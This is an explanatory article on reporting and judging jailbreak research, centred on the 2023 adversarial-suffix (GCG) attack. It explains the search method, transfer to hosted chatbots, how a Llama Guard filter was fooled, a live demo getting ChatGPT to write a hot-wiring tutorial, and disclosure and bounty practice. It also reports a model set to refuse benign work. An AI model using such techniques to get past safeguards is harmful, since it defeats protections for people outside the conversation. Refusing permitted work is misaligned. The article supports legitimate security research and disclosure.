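# Jailbreak findings fixed before peer review: how to disclose, re-test, report and judge them

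## Why a fix often arrives before the reviews

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give answers that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text by predicting the next words, which they learn to do from a vast amount of writing, including a good deal that a chatbot should not repeat. The developer (the company that trains or hosts a model and can change it) therefore trains the model further, partly to make it decline harmful requests. Researchers look for inputs that get past this training and publish what they find, mostly at conferences on computer security and machine learning.

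Researchers who write a paper about a jailbreak usually warn the developer as well. The developer may then block the attack months before peer review ends. A reviewer who tries the attack can find that it fails, and the paper's main number was measured on a system that no longer exists. A fix, also called a patch, is any change by the developer that stops a reported attack from working as reported, so a slightly different attack may still work.

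### What goes into a success rate

Most jailbreak papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets an answer that counts as harmful. If 30 of 50 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 60%. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides which answers count.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put this formally when they introduced PAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks. Call the target model T, the prompt P and the answer R. The model draws R at random from a distribution q_T(P), which depends on both the model and the prompt. A prompt is a jailbreak if

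JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P),

and JUDGE returns 0 for every answer that does not count. Averaging over N test requests gives the success rate of an attack A, which supplies a prompt P_i for each request:

ASR(A, T, JUDGE) = (1/N) × Σ JUDGE(P_i, R_i), where R_i ~ q_T(P_i).

The success rate depends on three things, but people who quote it tend to mention only the attack. Changing the model can change the rate greatly. In tests by Chao and colleagues, one method tried on the same 50 requests succeeded on 6% of them against two versions of Claude and 100% against Vicuna, a small research model. A fix replaces T with a different model and leaves the published attack unchanged.

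An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the judges used in seven jailbreak studies. One study counted an attack as a success if the answer contained no stock phrases of refusal. Others trained a classifier, or asked a second language model to assess how harmful the answer was or whether it broke a company's usage policy. Huang and colleagues warn that such differences can produce dramatically different rates for the same attack. They use a stricter criterion, which counts an attack as a success only if the answer shows an understanding of the malicious intent and gives a complete response. The judge they built on it agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 answers, but the human labellers applied the same criterion, so the agreement does not show whether the criterion is right. If one team measures before a fix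 and another measures after it with a different judge, they can find a drop in the success rate that the fix did not cause.

### Models that stay put and models that do not

Whether anyone can repeat a measurement depends on who holds the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer later releases a safer version, people who downloaded the old one still have it, so a reviewer can run the attack on the exact model that the authors attacked. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users only send and receive text. When the developer changes the model, users lose access to the previous version.

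Some developers reduce this problem by offering model snapshots, which are dated, named versions that they intend to keep unchanged. The name of OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, for instance, includes the date 13 June. Snapshots are mainly for programmers, who use them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and tools, and the company can change any of these without notice and without renaming the product. Chao and colleagues tested hosted models through APIs and cautioned that the web versions might behave differently. A claim that a jailbreak works on ChatGPT therefore applies to the product on a particular day, whereas a claim about a snapshot is more likely to stay true until the developer retires that snapshot.

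### The two clocks

A company that hosts its model can change it without users installing anything. A narrow fix, such as a filter for a known string, needs no retraining and can take only days. In July 2023, researchers published an attack that used adversarial suffixes, which are strings, found by automated search, that are added to a request so that the model complies. Developers then updated their chatbots against the reported strings, according to *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, a Science News article from the following winter.

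Developers can fix jailbreaks quickly, but some do not, so a fix does not always arrive before the reviews. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and identified five that succeeded on 95% of requests against the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and against GPT-4. The earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for that whole time, but it was public, so OpenAI had ample opportunity to find it.

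Academic publishing is slower and much more regular. Authors commonly begin by posting a preprint, a public manuscript that no reviewer has yet approved, on the server arXiv. They submit the paper to a conference, reviewers read it, the authors reply, the organisers decide, and the authors present the work some months later. USENIX, an association that runs one of the main security conferences, set these dates for the first of two submission rounds in its 2025 edition: papers due on 4 September 2024, replies to reviewers from 18 to 25 November, decisions on 11 December, final files on 30 January 2025, and the conference itself from 13 August. That is 14 weeks from submission to decision and more than 11 months from submission to conference. A reviewer who tried an attack on a hosted model just before the reply period would have done so nearly 11 weeks after submission. Other conferences can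 be quicker. Papers for the 2026 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), run by the engineering society IEEE, were due on 24 September 2025, and the conference was set to open six months later, on 23 March 2026.

Papers often take longer than one round of review, because the wait also includes any time before submission and any earlier rejections. Besides PAIR and the study of shared prompts, three other well-known papers give a sense of the range. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2025) studied the effect of changing a request's tense. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) exploited models' difficulty reading pictures made of typed characters.

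| Paper | First preprint | Venue | Conference | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues (PAIR) | 12 October 2023 | SaTML 2025 | April 2025 | 18 |
| Russinovich and colleagues (Crescendo) | 2 April 2024 | USENIX Security 2025 | August 2025 | 16 |
| Shen and colleagues ("Do Anything Now") | 7 August 2023 | CCS 2024 | October 2024 | 14 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (past tense) | 16 July 2024 | ICLR 2025 | April 2025 | 9 |
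| Jiang and colleagues (ArtPrompt) | 19 February 2024 | ACL 2024 | August 2024 | 6 |

The median is 14 months. Five famous papers are not a random sample, and the count leaves out work that no conference ever accepted. Counting to the conference date also overstates the wait for a decision. Jiang and colleagues already listed their paper as forthcoming at ACL in a version dated 7 June 2024, less than four months after the first version. Workshops usually review more lightly and present papers sooner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion presented at one on 15 December 2024, five months after their preprint and four months before the main conference. The table can also understate how long a developer has to work on a fix, because authors who observe an embargo (a wait between the private report and publication) warn the developer before the first date in the table.

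Microsoft, where Crescendo's authors work, reported the attack to the affected developers and described in a blog post how it had strengthened its own defences, as SC Magazine recounted in *Microsoft's AI Watchdog defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. This happened long before the paper reached its conference. Stronger defences are not the same as a fix, since an attack can become harder and still work some of the time.

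Authors keep adding tests and data while they wait for reviews. The current version of the Crescendo paper includes tests on LLaMA-3 70b, which Meta released on 18 April 2024, sixteen days after the first preprint. The past-tense paper covers OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out two months after that paper's first version. Shen and colleagues extended their collection to December 2023, four months after their original posting. A paper with a single publication year can therefore contain measurements from quite different dates, and readers need the date of each test to know which ones came before a fix.

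### A leak with a repair, and a tendency without one

People in computer security have dealt for decades with flaws that vendors fix before publication. Only some of their habits suit jailbreak research, and a recent leak in ChatGPT helps show which.

ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment, which OpenAI had cut off from the internet so that code could not send a user's data elsewhere. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the environment could still look up website addresses, and that information could leave inside those lookups. A malicious prompt that a user had copied from a web page could start the leak, as could instructions hidden in a customised version of ChatGPT. The user saw no warning. OpenAI finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026, 38 days before the security company Check Point published its account on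 30 March.

The model treated the environment as sealed and did not detect that data was leaving, so nobody had to overcome a refusal, and this was not a jailbreak. The difference is clearest in the repair. Engineers can identify the fault, close the route, and check that nothing gets out through it. After that, no wording of the malicious prompt can send data through that route. Later readers lose almost nothing by being unable to reproduce the flaw.

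A fix that comes after a report may not have been caused by it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* correctly reported that the update followed the researchers' report to OpenAI, but Check Point Research adds that OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally. Likewise, researchers whose jailbreak suddenly stops working can't infer from that alone that the developer acted on their email.

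Refusal has no comparable route for a developer to close. A model's tendency to decline a request is a matter of probabilities spread across its parameters, and the largest language models already had 100 billion or more of these when the Science News article appeared. Further training shifts those probabilities. In that article, the computer scientist Sameer Singh said of alignment training, "you're just changing the way it expresses things". The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and a developer cannot easily remove it, because a model that has learned chemistry from respectable textbooks may also be able to explain how to poison someone. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, call this the gap between what a model "can" do and what it "will" do. A jailbreak narrows that gap, which will exist as long as companies want models that know chemistry.

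The past-tense result is probably the clearest example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that putting a harmful request into the past tense often got many leading models of the time to answer it. The two versions mean nearly the same thing to a person, but the models' training to refuse one had not carried over to the other. When a developer adds past-tense examples to the training data, the model's behaviour changes on those examples and, to some extent, on similar requests. Only further testing can show how far the change extends.

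The contrast between software flaws and model weaknesses can be pushed too far. Developers also surround their models with filters, which they can replace or tighten separately. Fixing one software flaw, meanwhile, does not show whether others remain. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reported that the February repair was OpenAI's second major one that week, after a flaw in its coding tool Codex. *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (송, 2026) reported that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode, an advanced security setting in ChatGPT, through the handling of pop-up windows, and that OpenAI had patched it on 18 September, seven months after the February repair. Retraining could also, in principle, remove a model's weakness far beyond the examples used. The absence of a faulty line of code does not prove that a weakness survives, but it does mean there is no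 quick way to check that the weakness has gone.

### Three questions for authors and reviewers

When an attack has stopped working, its authors and reviewers therefore need to find out what was true when the authors measured it, what the fix changed, and what remains. We can separate these questions using the earlier notation, where T₀ is the model the authors attacked, T₁ is the model after the fix, and the judge is the same for both.

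If ASR(A, T₀) was measured properly, it remains a historical fact, and a rate of zero today does not contradict it. The effect of the fix is the difference between ASR(A, T₀) and ASR(A, T₁). A team can estimate this difference by replaying the old attack, provided that it still has access to something like T₀ or a good record of how T₀ behaved.

The remaining quantity, ASR(A′, T₁) for every attack A′ that shares a cause with A, is harder to measure because it includes attacks that nobody has written yet. Security researchers would call this family of attacks a vulnerability class. No experiment can test them all. A single A′ that works shows that the weakness is still there, but if every attempt fails, the weakness may remain, and how much those failures count as evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

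## The 2023 adversarial suffix attack and its blocked strings

Zou, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety wrote a program that finds adversarial suffixes automatically. They described it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which they released on 27 July 2023, days after warning AI companies. They predicted that their own examples would probably stop working. The companies blocked published suffixes that summer, but in December Zico Kolter, a co-author, could still get ChatGPT to comply in front of an audience.

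According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had got the method to work on an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They had not planned to attack commercial products, but while they were discussing the result, Wang decided to try the method on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked there too.

### How the search finds a suffix

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model refuses because training has made the opening words of a refusal likely. The team's method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open by agreeing to help instead.

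Write x for the harmful request, s for the suffix, and y₁ to y_m for the tokens of the agreeable opening. GCG tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(s) = −Σ log p(y_j | x, s, y₁ … y_{j−1}), summed over j = 1 … m.

Each p is the probability of one token of the opening, given the request, the suffix and the tokens before it. If the opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the whole opening has a probability of 0.05 and the loss is 3.0 (with natural logarithms). A better suffix might raise the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, which would lower the loss to 0.6.

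The opening contains nothing harmful, so whoever runs the search does not need to know the answer to the request. Kolter (2023) said in a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that it was amazing that a model which opened this way went on to give the rest of the answer.

Finding the suffix is difficult because tokens are discrete, so the program can't change one slightly and see whether the loss improves. GCG instead uses gradients as a rough guide. A gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in the input, and one calculation on an open-weight model gives an estimate for every possible token at every position in the suffix. These estimates are poor when a whole token changes, so the program uses them only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on each shortlisted suffix, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process. The method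 is called "greedy coordinate gradient" because it uses gradients to change one position (a coordinate) at a time and greedily takes the best swap it finds. Kolter called it about the simplest thing anyone could do with gradient information.

A suffix found for one request on one model might be useless anywhere else. The team therefore added up the loss over many requests i and several models k:

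L_total(s) = Σ_k Σ_i L_{k,i}(s).

A single suffix has to lower the total, so it can't depend much on the wording of any one request. The calculation requires the model's parameters, which the team did not have for the models behind ChatGPT, Bard or Claude, so they ran the search on open-weight models and pasted the finished suffixes into the hosted ones. When an attack built on one model works on another, researchers call it transfer.

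### Why blocking one string leaves others

The search makes random choices, so two runs can produce quite different suffixes. The team's tests on hosted models started from three suffixes, two from runs that differed only in those choices and one from a run that included additional models. If a developer filters out the first suffix, the model's parameters stay the same, so the other two are as likely to work as before. In the notation introduced earlier, T₁ behaves exactly like T₀ except when the blocked string appears.

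Commentators immediately saw that blocking the reported prompts would not protect against others produced by the same process. Discover Magazine made this point in *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content*. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) agreed that OpenAI could patch the published example but added that there were "infinitely more where that came from". Zou and colleagues also wrote of a "virtually unlimited number" of such attacks.

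Nobody has counted the supply of strings that those phrases describe. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ different ten-token strings, but nearly all of them presumably do nothing. Kolter gave a reason to think that the supply of useful strings is smaller than it looks. The search sometimes found strings with a recognisable meaning, including one that people had already found by hand, and he took this as some hope that developers could limit the range of possible attacks.

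Besides filtering strings, developers can train a model on suffixes until it refuses in spite of them, which researchers call adversarial training. When an audience member asked about this, Kolter said that anyone with the parameters of a retrained open-weight model can search again and find a different string. With a retrained hosted model, he said, the old attack would not simply carry over, and an outsider has no gradients to search with. He thought that building an open imitation of the hosted model might get round this, but said it remained to be seen. So there was good reason to expect attackers to find a new string after a narrow filter or the retraining of an open-weight model, but for a thoroughly retrained hosted model this was still a conjecture.

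A filter can also be a language model, which makes it open to the same search. Shortly before the talk, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Kolter said the team ran their method on it later on the day of its release and found text that made it label a harmful request safe. He said the same text then worked for anything else they added it to. He acknowledged that Meta had not been trying to defend against this.

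### The tests on hosted models

To measure transfer, the team collected 388 harmful requests that the search had not used. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfill the request, and acknowledged that a person might have to judge this. This standard is looser than that of Huang and colleagues, who require a complete answer. It measures whether the model complied, without checking whether its instructions would work.

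The team named a snapshot for GPT-4, gpt4-0314, but their tables list GPT-3.5 only as gpt-3.5-turbo, a name that OpenAI can point at a new model. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced that the name would switch to a new model on 27 June 2023, and that programmers who wanted the March version after that date would have to ask for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The paper appeared a month later. The GPT-3.5 figures probably belong to the March snapshot, but if the team ran any of those tests in July under the plain name, they attacked its successor. A test date beside each figure would show which model they attacked.

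The other hosted models were two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The team had built the suffixes on Vicuna, and one of them also on Guanaco, another family of open-weight chatbots. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
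| With a suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With several suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble: success if any suffix works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People who cite the paper's results on hosted models tend to use the bottom row, which gives the ensemble result. For each request, the team tried the three short suffixes and the joined one, and recorded a success if any of the four worked. On GPT-3.5, 336 of the 388 requests (86.6%) got through in up to four attempts. No single input worked on more than 79.6% of requests, and no short suffix worked on more than 47.4%. The ensemble result is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it isn't the success rate of any single string that a developer might block.

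PaLM-2 had more chances to fail than the other models. The team set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to answer in a repeatable way, so each input needed only one answer. PaLM-2's answers varied, so the team checked eight for each input and recorded a success if any of them complied. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in eight independent tries 57% of the time. With four suffixes, a request to PaLM-2 could have had up to 32 chances, so its 66.0% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%. The GPT-4 figure is also harder to interpret because that model complied with 8.0% of the requests without any attack.

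Claude 2 complied with only 8 of the 388 requests. The team agreed that newer models seemed more resistant, but they were unsure how much the comparison showed because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. In image recognition research, attacks transfer more easily between two models when one has learned from the other's output, so a suffix built on Vicuna may simply work better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. The team proposed building similar imitations of Claude to see whether the success rate rose. They also reported a few cases in which some manual preparation, combined with a suffix, got Claude 2 to comply. The Claude website seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, which the API did not, so tests of "Claude 2" through the website and the API may have tested different systems.

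By December, Kolter thought that Vicuna's connection with ChatGPT could not be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also worked on models without that connection. He hypothesized that the models shared weaknesses because they had learned from much the same text. Either way, a suffix built for other models is a weak test of Claude 2, and its failure there is little evidence that an attack designed for Claude 2 would also fail.

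### A paper with several headline rates

The team's overview of the results gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, both higher than in the table. If both figures refer to the same 388 requests, the differences are 5 and 26 successes. Elsewhere the text gives "up to 84%" for the two OpenAI models, and a later summary gives "over 50%" for hosted models such as GPT-4, which fits 53.6% but not the table's 46.9%. One figure for open-weight models also differs slightly, at 57% in the table and 55% in the text.

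Leftovers from earlier drafts are the most likely explanation. The gaps are too small to affect the main finding, that suffixes built on small open-weight models often worked on hosted ones, but they matter to anyone measuring a fix. Suppose a developer changes GPT-3.5, and a reviewer then replays the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco and finds that it succeeds 40% of the time. The same suffix scored 47.4% before the change, so its success rate has fallen by about seven points. Comparing the new result with the ensemble's 86.6%, the paper's most quotable number, would wrongly make the change seem to have cut the attack's success rate by more than half.

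The team also tried rewording the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5. One author rewrote the human-readable part of each by hand, in at most 30 seconds, and got nearly all of them through. This may be closer to what a real attacker would do, but the reported rate is easy to misread because it measures the effect of the suffix and a skilled person's rewording together. Another team could not repeat it exactly, even on an unchanged model.

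### The half that anyone can still repeat

The attack succeeded more often on open-weight models, where the team could run the search directly on the model they were attacking. They tested small versions of Vicuna and of Llama 2, Meta's chatbot, on two kinds of task. In one, the model had to produce a specified harmful string exactly, so no judge was needed to decide whether the attack had worked. In the other, it had to attempt a harmful request, as in the tests on hosted models.

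| Task | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings, one attack for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful requests, one suffix for each | 99% | 56% |
| One suffix for all requests, tested on those used in the search | 100% | 88% |
| The same suffix, tested on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that a single string can work on requests that the search never used. Llama 2 is the better test of GCG on this task. GCG and AutoPrompt, an older search technique, both reached 98% on the new requests with Vicuna, but on Llama 2 GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%. The two methods also differed on Vicuna when the goal was to produce exact strings, with GCG producing 88% of them and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama 2, one shared suffix did better than suffixes made separately for each request, which is a little odd, although the two experiments used different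 numbers of requests.

Anyone who has those versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 can still check these figures with the code and data the team released alongside the paper. A new run would probably find different suffixes, but its success rates should be close to the old ones if the original measurements were sound. Researchers can also try the method on newer open-weight models. Tan did this in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* and found that success rates fell as the models got larger.

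The results on hosted models have been harder to preserve. The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry* reported that OpenAI first planned to withdraw gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314 on 13 September 2023, 48 days after the paper's release. After customers objected, OpenAI kept the two snapshots until at least 13 June 2024. The GPT-4 snapshot lasted well beyond that. In *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the automation software company Make told customers when they would lose access to it.

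According to Make's notice, customers' existing automations would keep running, but their requests would go to GPT-4.1, and the menu might still show the old model's name. A researcher who reran the 2023 attack through such a service could record a result for gpt-4-0314 without having reached that model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 2's retirement date as 21 July 2025, so outsiders can no longer check the 2.1% figure or test the team's suggestion that a better-matched attack would have raised it.

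### A few days' notice, and a narrow block

Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so the embargo can have lasted a few days at most. Metz did not list Meta, and Zou and colleagues described the recipients as the companies that host the closed models they attacked. A private warning was less useful to Meta because, although it could train a safer successor to Llama 2, it could not add a filter to copies that people were running on their own computers.

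The team released the method in full but held back some of the suffixes. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones were already in the literature, and that any dedicated group would have found it. Manual jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so they judged the additional harm to be small for the time being. Holding back suffixes stops people from simply copying them, but it hardly slows down someone who can run the released code to generate more.

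On their website, the authors warned that some of the exact strings "will likely cease to function after some time". They also doubted whether developers could ever fully patch the underlying behaviour, since researchers had spent ten years on similar attacks against image-recognition systems without solving the problem. So the authors had told readers, before any fix, that they expected the search to be able to produce new working strings even after these particular ones failed.

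None of the companies claimed to have solved the problem. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Metz that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust, and Google's spokesman said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* summarised similar replies to the magazine Wired, in which OpenAI and Google said they were looking into the findings and Anthropic said it was experimenting with ways to strengthen its model's guardrails. These were statements of intent, from which an outsider could not learn what had changed or when.

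Kolter told Wired that the team had thousands of such strings, and he sent the magazine some new ones. The strings came from one search and probably share a cause, which makes them one vulnerability class rather than thousands of separate weaknesses. Still, there are so many that a developer who blocks them one at a time will struggle to stop the attack.

Kolter thought that the companies had added a regex, a rule that matches a pattern of characters, to block the exact string that had appeared in an article about the work. He doubted that they had done anything else in response to the disclosure, and supposed that they had blocked that string only because so many people were pasting it in. He was judging from outside, and companies do not usually publish their filters. But his account is consistent with the short notice, since such a rule takes very little time to write, and with what he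 was able to do on stage.

### The demonstration in December

Kolter opened his talk, dated 9 December 2023, by running the attack live on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. He asked for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, and the model refused. When he added a suffix to the request, the model wrote the tutorial on the first attempt, with a warning that this was illegal. He had told the audience that the attack worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break. He also said he had no idea whether the instructions were any good.

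One success with a prepared string does not establish a success rate, since an attack that works half the time will succeed on the first attempt in half of all demonstrations. But it is enough to refute the claim that ChatGPT had become immune to adversarial suffixes, and it came more than four months after the disclosure. Kolter did not say when the team had found the string, which matters for judging the fix. If the string dated from July, the demonstration shows that the block had missed it. Only a string found after the block, preferably by a search that took the block into account, would show that the search could keep up with a developer trying to stop it.

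Kolter also said that about two months before the talk, the team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT. The chatbot would start to write an answer, then go back and refuse. Later the attacks worked again. Kolter guessed, but said he couldn't confirm, that OpenAI had added a second model to check the content, a broader defence than a string filter, and had removed it because it got in the way of ordinary use. Whatever the cause, the attack failed in the autumn and succeeded in December, so a researcher who tested it only once could have got either result.

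Anthropic seems to have gone well beyond blocking a single string. Kolter said there was "something going on with Claude 2", and that the company had since applied it to Claude 1, which had become much more robust than when his team measured it. The 47.9% for Claude 1 was therefore out of date by December. Kolter drew little confidence from the improvement because his team could still break the model with a little manual work. He thought a good enough search should always beat a person working by hand, so the failure of the automatic attack meant only that the search needed to be better. That is a reasonable expectation, but the team had not yet shown it for Claude.

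### A famous preprint

The paper seems never to have appeared at a peer-reviewed conference or in a journal, and the authors' website lists neither, so reviewers did not have to decide publicly what to do about its blocked strings. If the team had submitted it on the day of its release to a conference with the 14-week timetable that USENIX later used, the decision would have come on 2 November 2023. A reviewer who pasted a blocked string into ChatGPT in August would have seen a refusal. Another who tried a fresh suffix in early October might have seen the chatbot begin an answer and abandon it. Both would have been testing the website, while the paper's table covered models that the team had reached through an API. Under OpenAI's original timetable, the company would have withdrawn the two March snapshots seven weeks before the decision.

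## Telling the developer and choosing when to publish

The team behind the 2023 suffixes gave the companies a few days' notice, released its method and withheld some strings. Another team, which got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, waited 90 days. Both had to improvise, because the conventions for reporting software flaws assume that a flaw is either fixed or not, and many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which they accept other reports. Authors have to decide for themselves whether to warn anyone, whom to warn, what to send and how long to wait.

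### Does the finding need a private report?

A private warning is worth sending if someone can use the time before publication to reduce the harm. It achieves little if the prompt is already widely shared online, or if the answers are no worse than what a search engine returns. In less clear cases, people can disagree about how serious a finding is, or even whether it is a jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

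The software developer Simon Willison collected reactions on his blog, including one from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report. She said that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that this was "the model working as intended". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a minor bypass. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The finding still counts as a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused one wording of the task and did much the same work under another. It refused mostly harmless work because Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many benign requests along with the dangerous ones.

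After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Assessors score four things: how far the answers take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the answers add nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

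One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. An author can ask of any jailbreak, including one unrelated to hacking, what the model's answers would let an attacker do that they could not already do.

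A jailbreak scores zero for how easily someone could get hold of the technique while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. The same finding can therefore rate higher after publication than before, so an author deciding whether to publish should use the rating the jailbreak would have the day after the paper appears.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It drafted the scale just after a finding it considered minor led to the loss of its two newest models for over two weeks, and such findings score low on it. The scale may still be sound, and Anthropic says it is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but a developer's own rating should not determine whether its critics may publish.

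### Which developers to tell

When an attack transfers, several companies may need a warning. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in more than one AI service to report it to each separately, and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. The developer of every hosted model on which the attack worked should get a report. The developer of an open-weight model should get one too, and can use it when training a successor.

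Authors can't test every model, and an attack that works on four of them probably works on others. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) passes reports of software flaws between finders and vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it shares details with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. But each additional recipient could leak the details. It seems sensible to write to all the developers on the same day and give them the same publication date, because otherwise the first company to announce a fix may alert attackers before the others have had time to respond.

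Finding someone to write to can be difficult. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for public policies or contacts for reporting flaws at 264 AI companies, taken from product lists kept by the research firm Gartner. They found none at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make the models, only 8% had no way to receive a report. Most of the companies without one build tools and applications, often on someone else's model.

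A developer may not answer a report sent to its published address. A researcher called Malinor claimed to have waited 94 days for a substantive response from Anthropic about a safety problem in Claude. According to clawdbytes (2026), which relayed the claim, Malinor got no reply from the mailbox that Anthropic designates for such reports, and received only two templated messages. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account. Even so, an author who emails a jailbreak to a developer should keep a copy and try a second route if there is no reply within a week.

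Piao and colleagues mention earlier calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and a system for passing reports between companies in a supply chain. The reporting system would help most with transfer, since authors would not have to guess which products contain the model they broke.

### What the companies accept, and what they pay for

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Piao and colleagues recorded which kinds of AI flaw each policy included or excluded. Two of them independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaking accepted it, compared with 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Eleven companies is a small sample, and the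 study covered only written policies, not how companies treated the reports they received.

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense in ordinary security work, where an attack needs a victim and a person who tricks their own chatbot hasn't broken into anyone else's account. It makes less sense if the chatbot's answer helps the user hurt someone outside the conversation. The second is an argument about bounties, because a company that pays for each jailbreak can't predict the total cost if there will always be more.

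OpenAI (2026) drew a similar line in March, when it opened a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI's examples are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but few jailbreaks will meet the second condition.

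In a May 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty and asks people to email them to a separate mailbox. Its disclosure policy gives a different address. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had opened a third route, a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for jailbreaks found in Fable 5 that help with hacking.

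Piao and colleagues reviewed policies collected up to August 2025 and rated Google and Microsoft among the nine most active supporters of AI reports. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks. Microsoft published its own table for rating the severity of AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mainly to adjust the rewards. Both companies may have changed their rules since.

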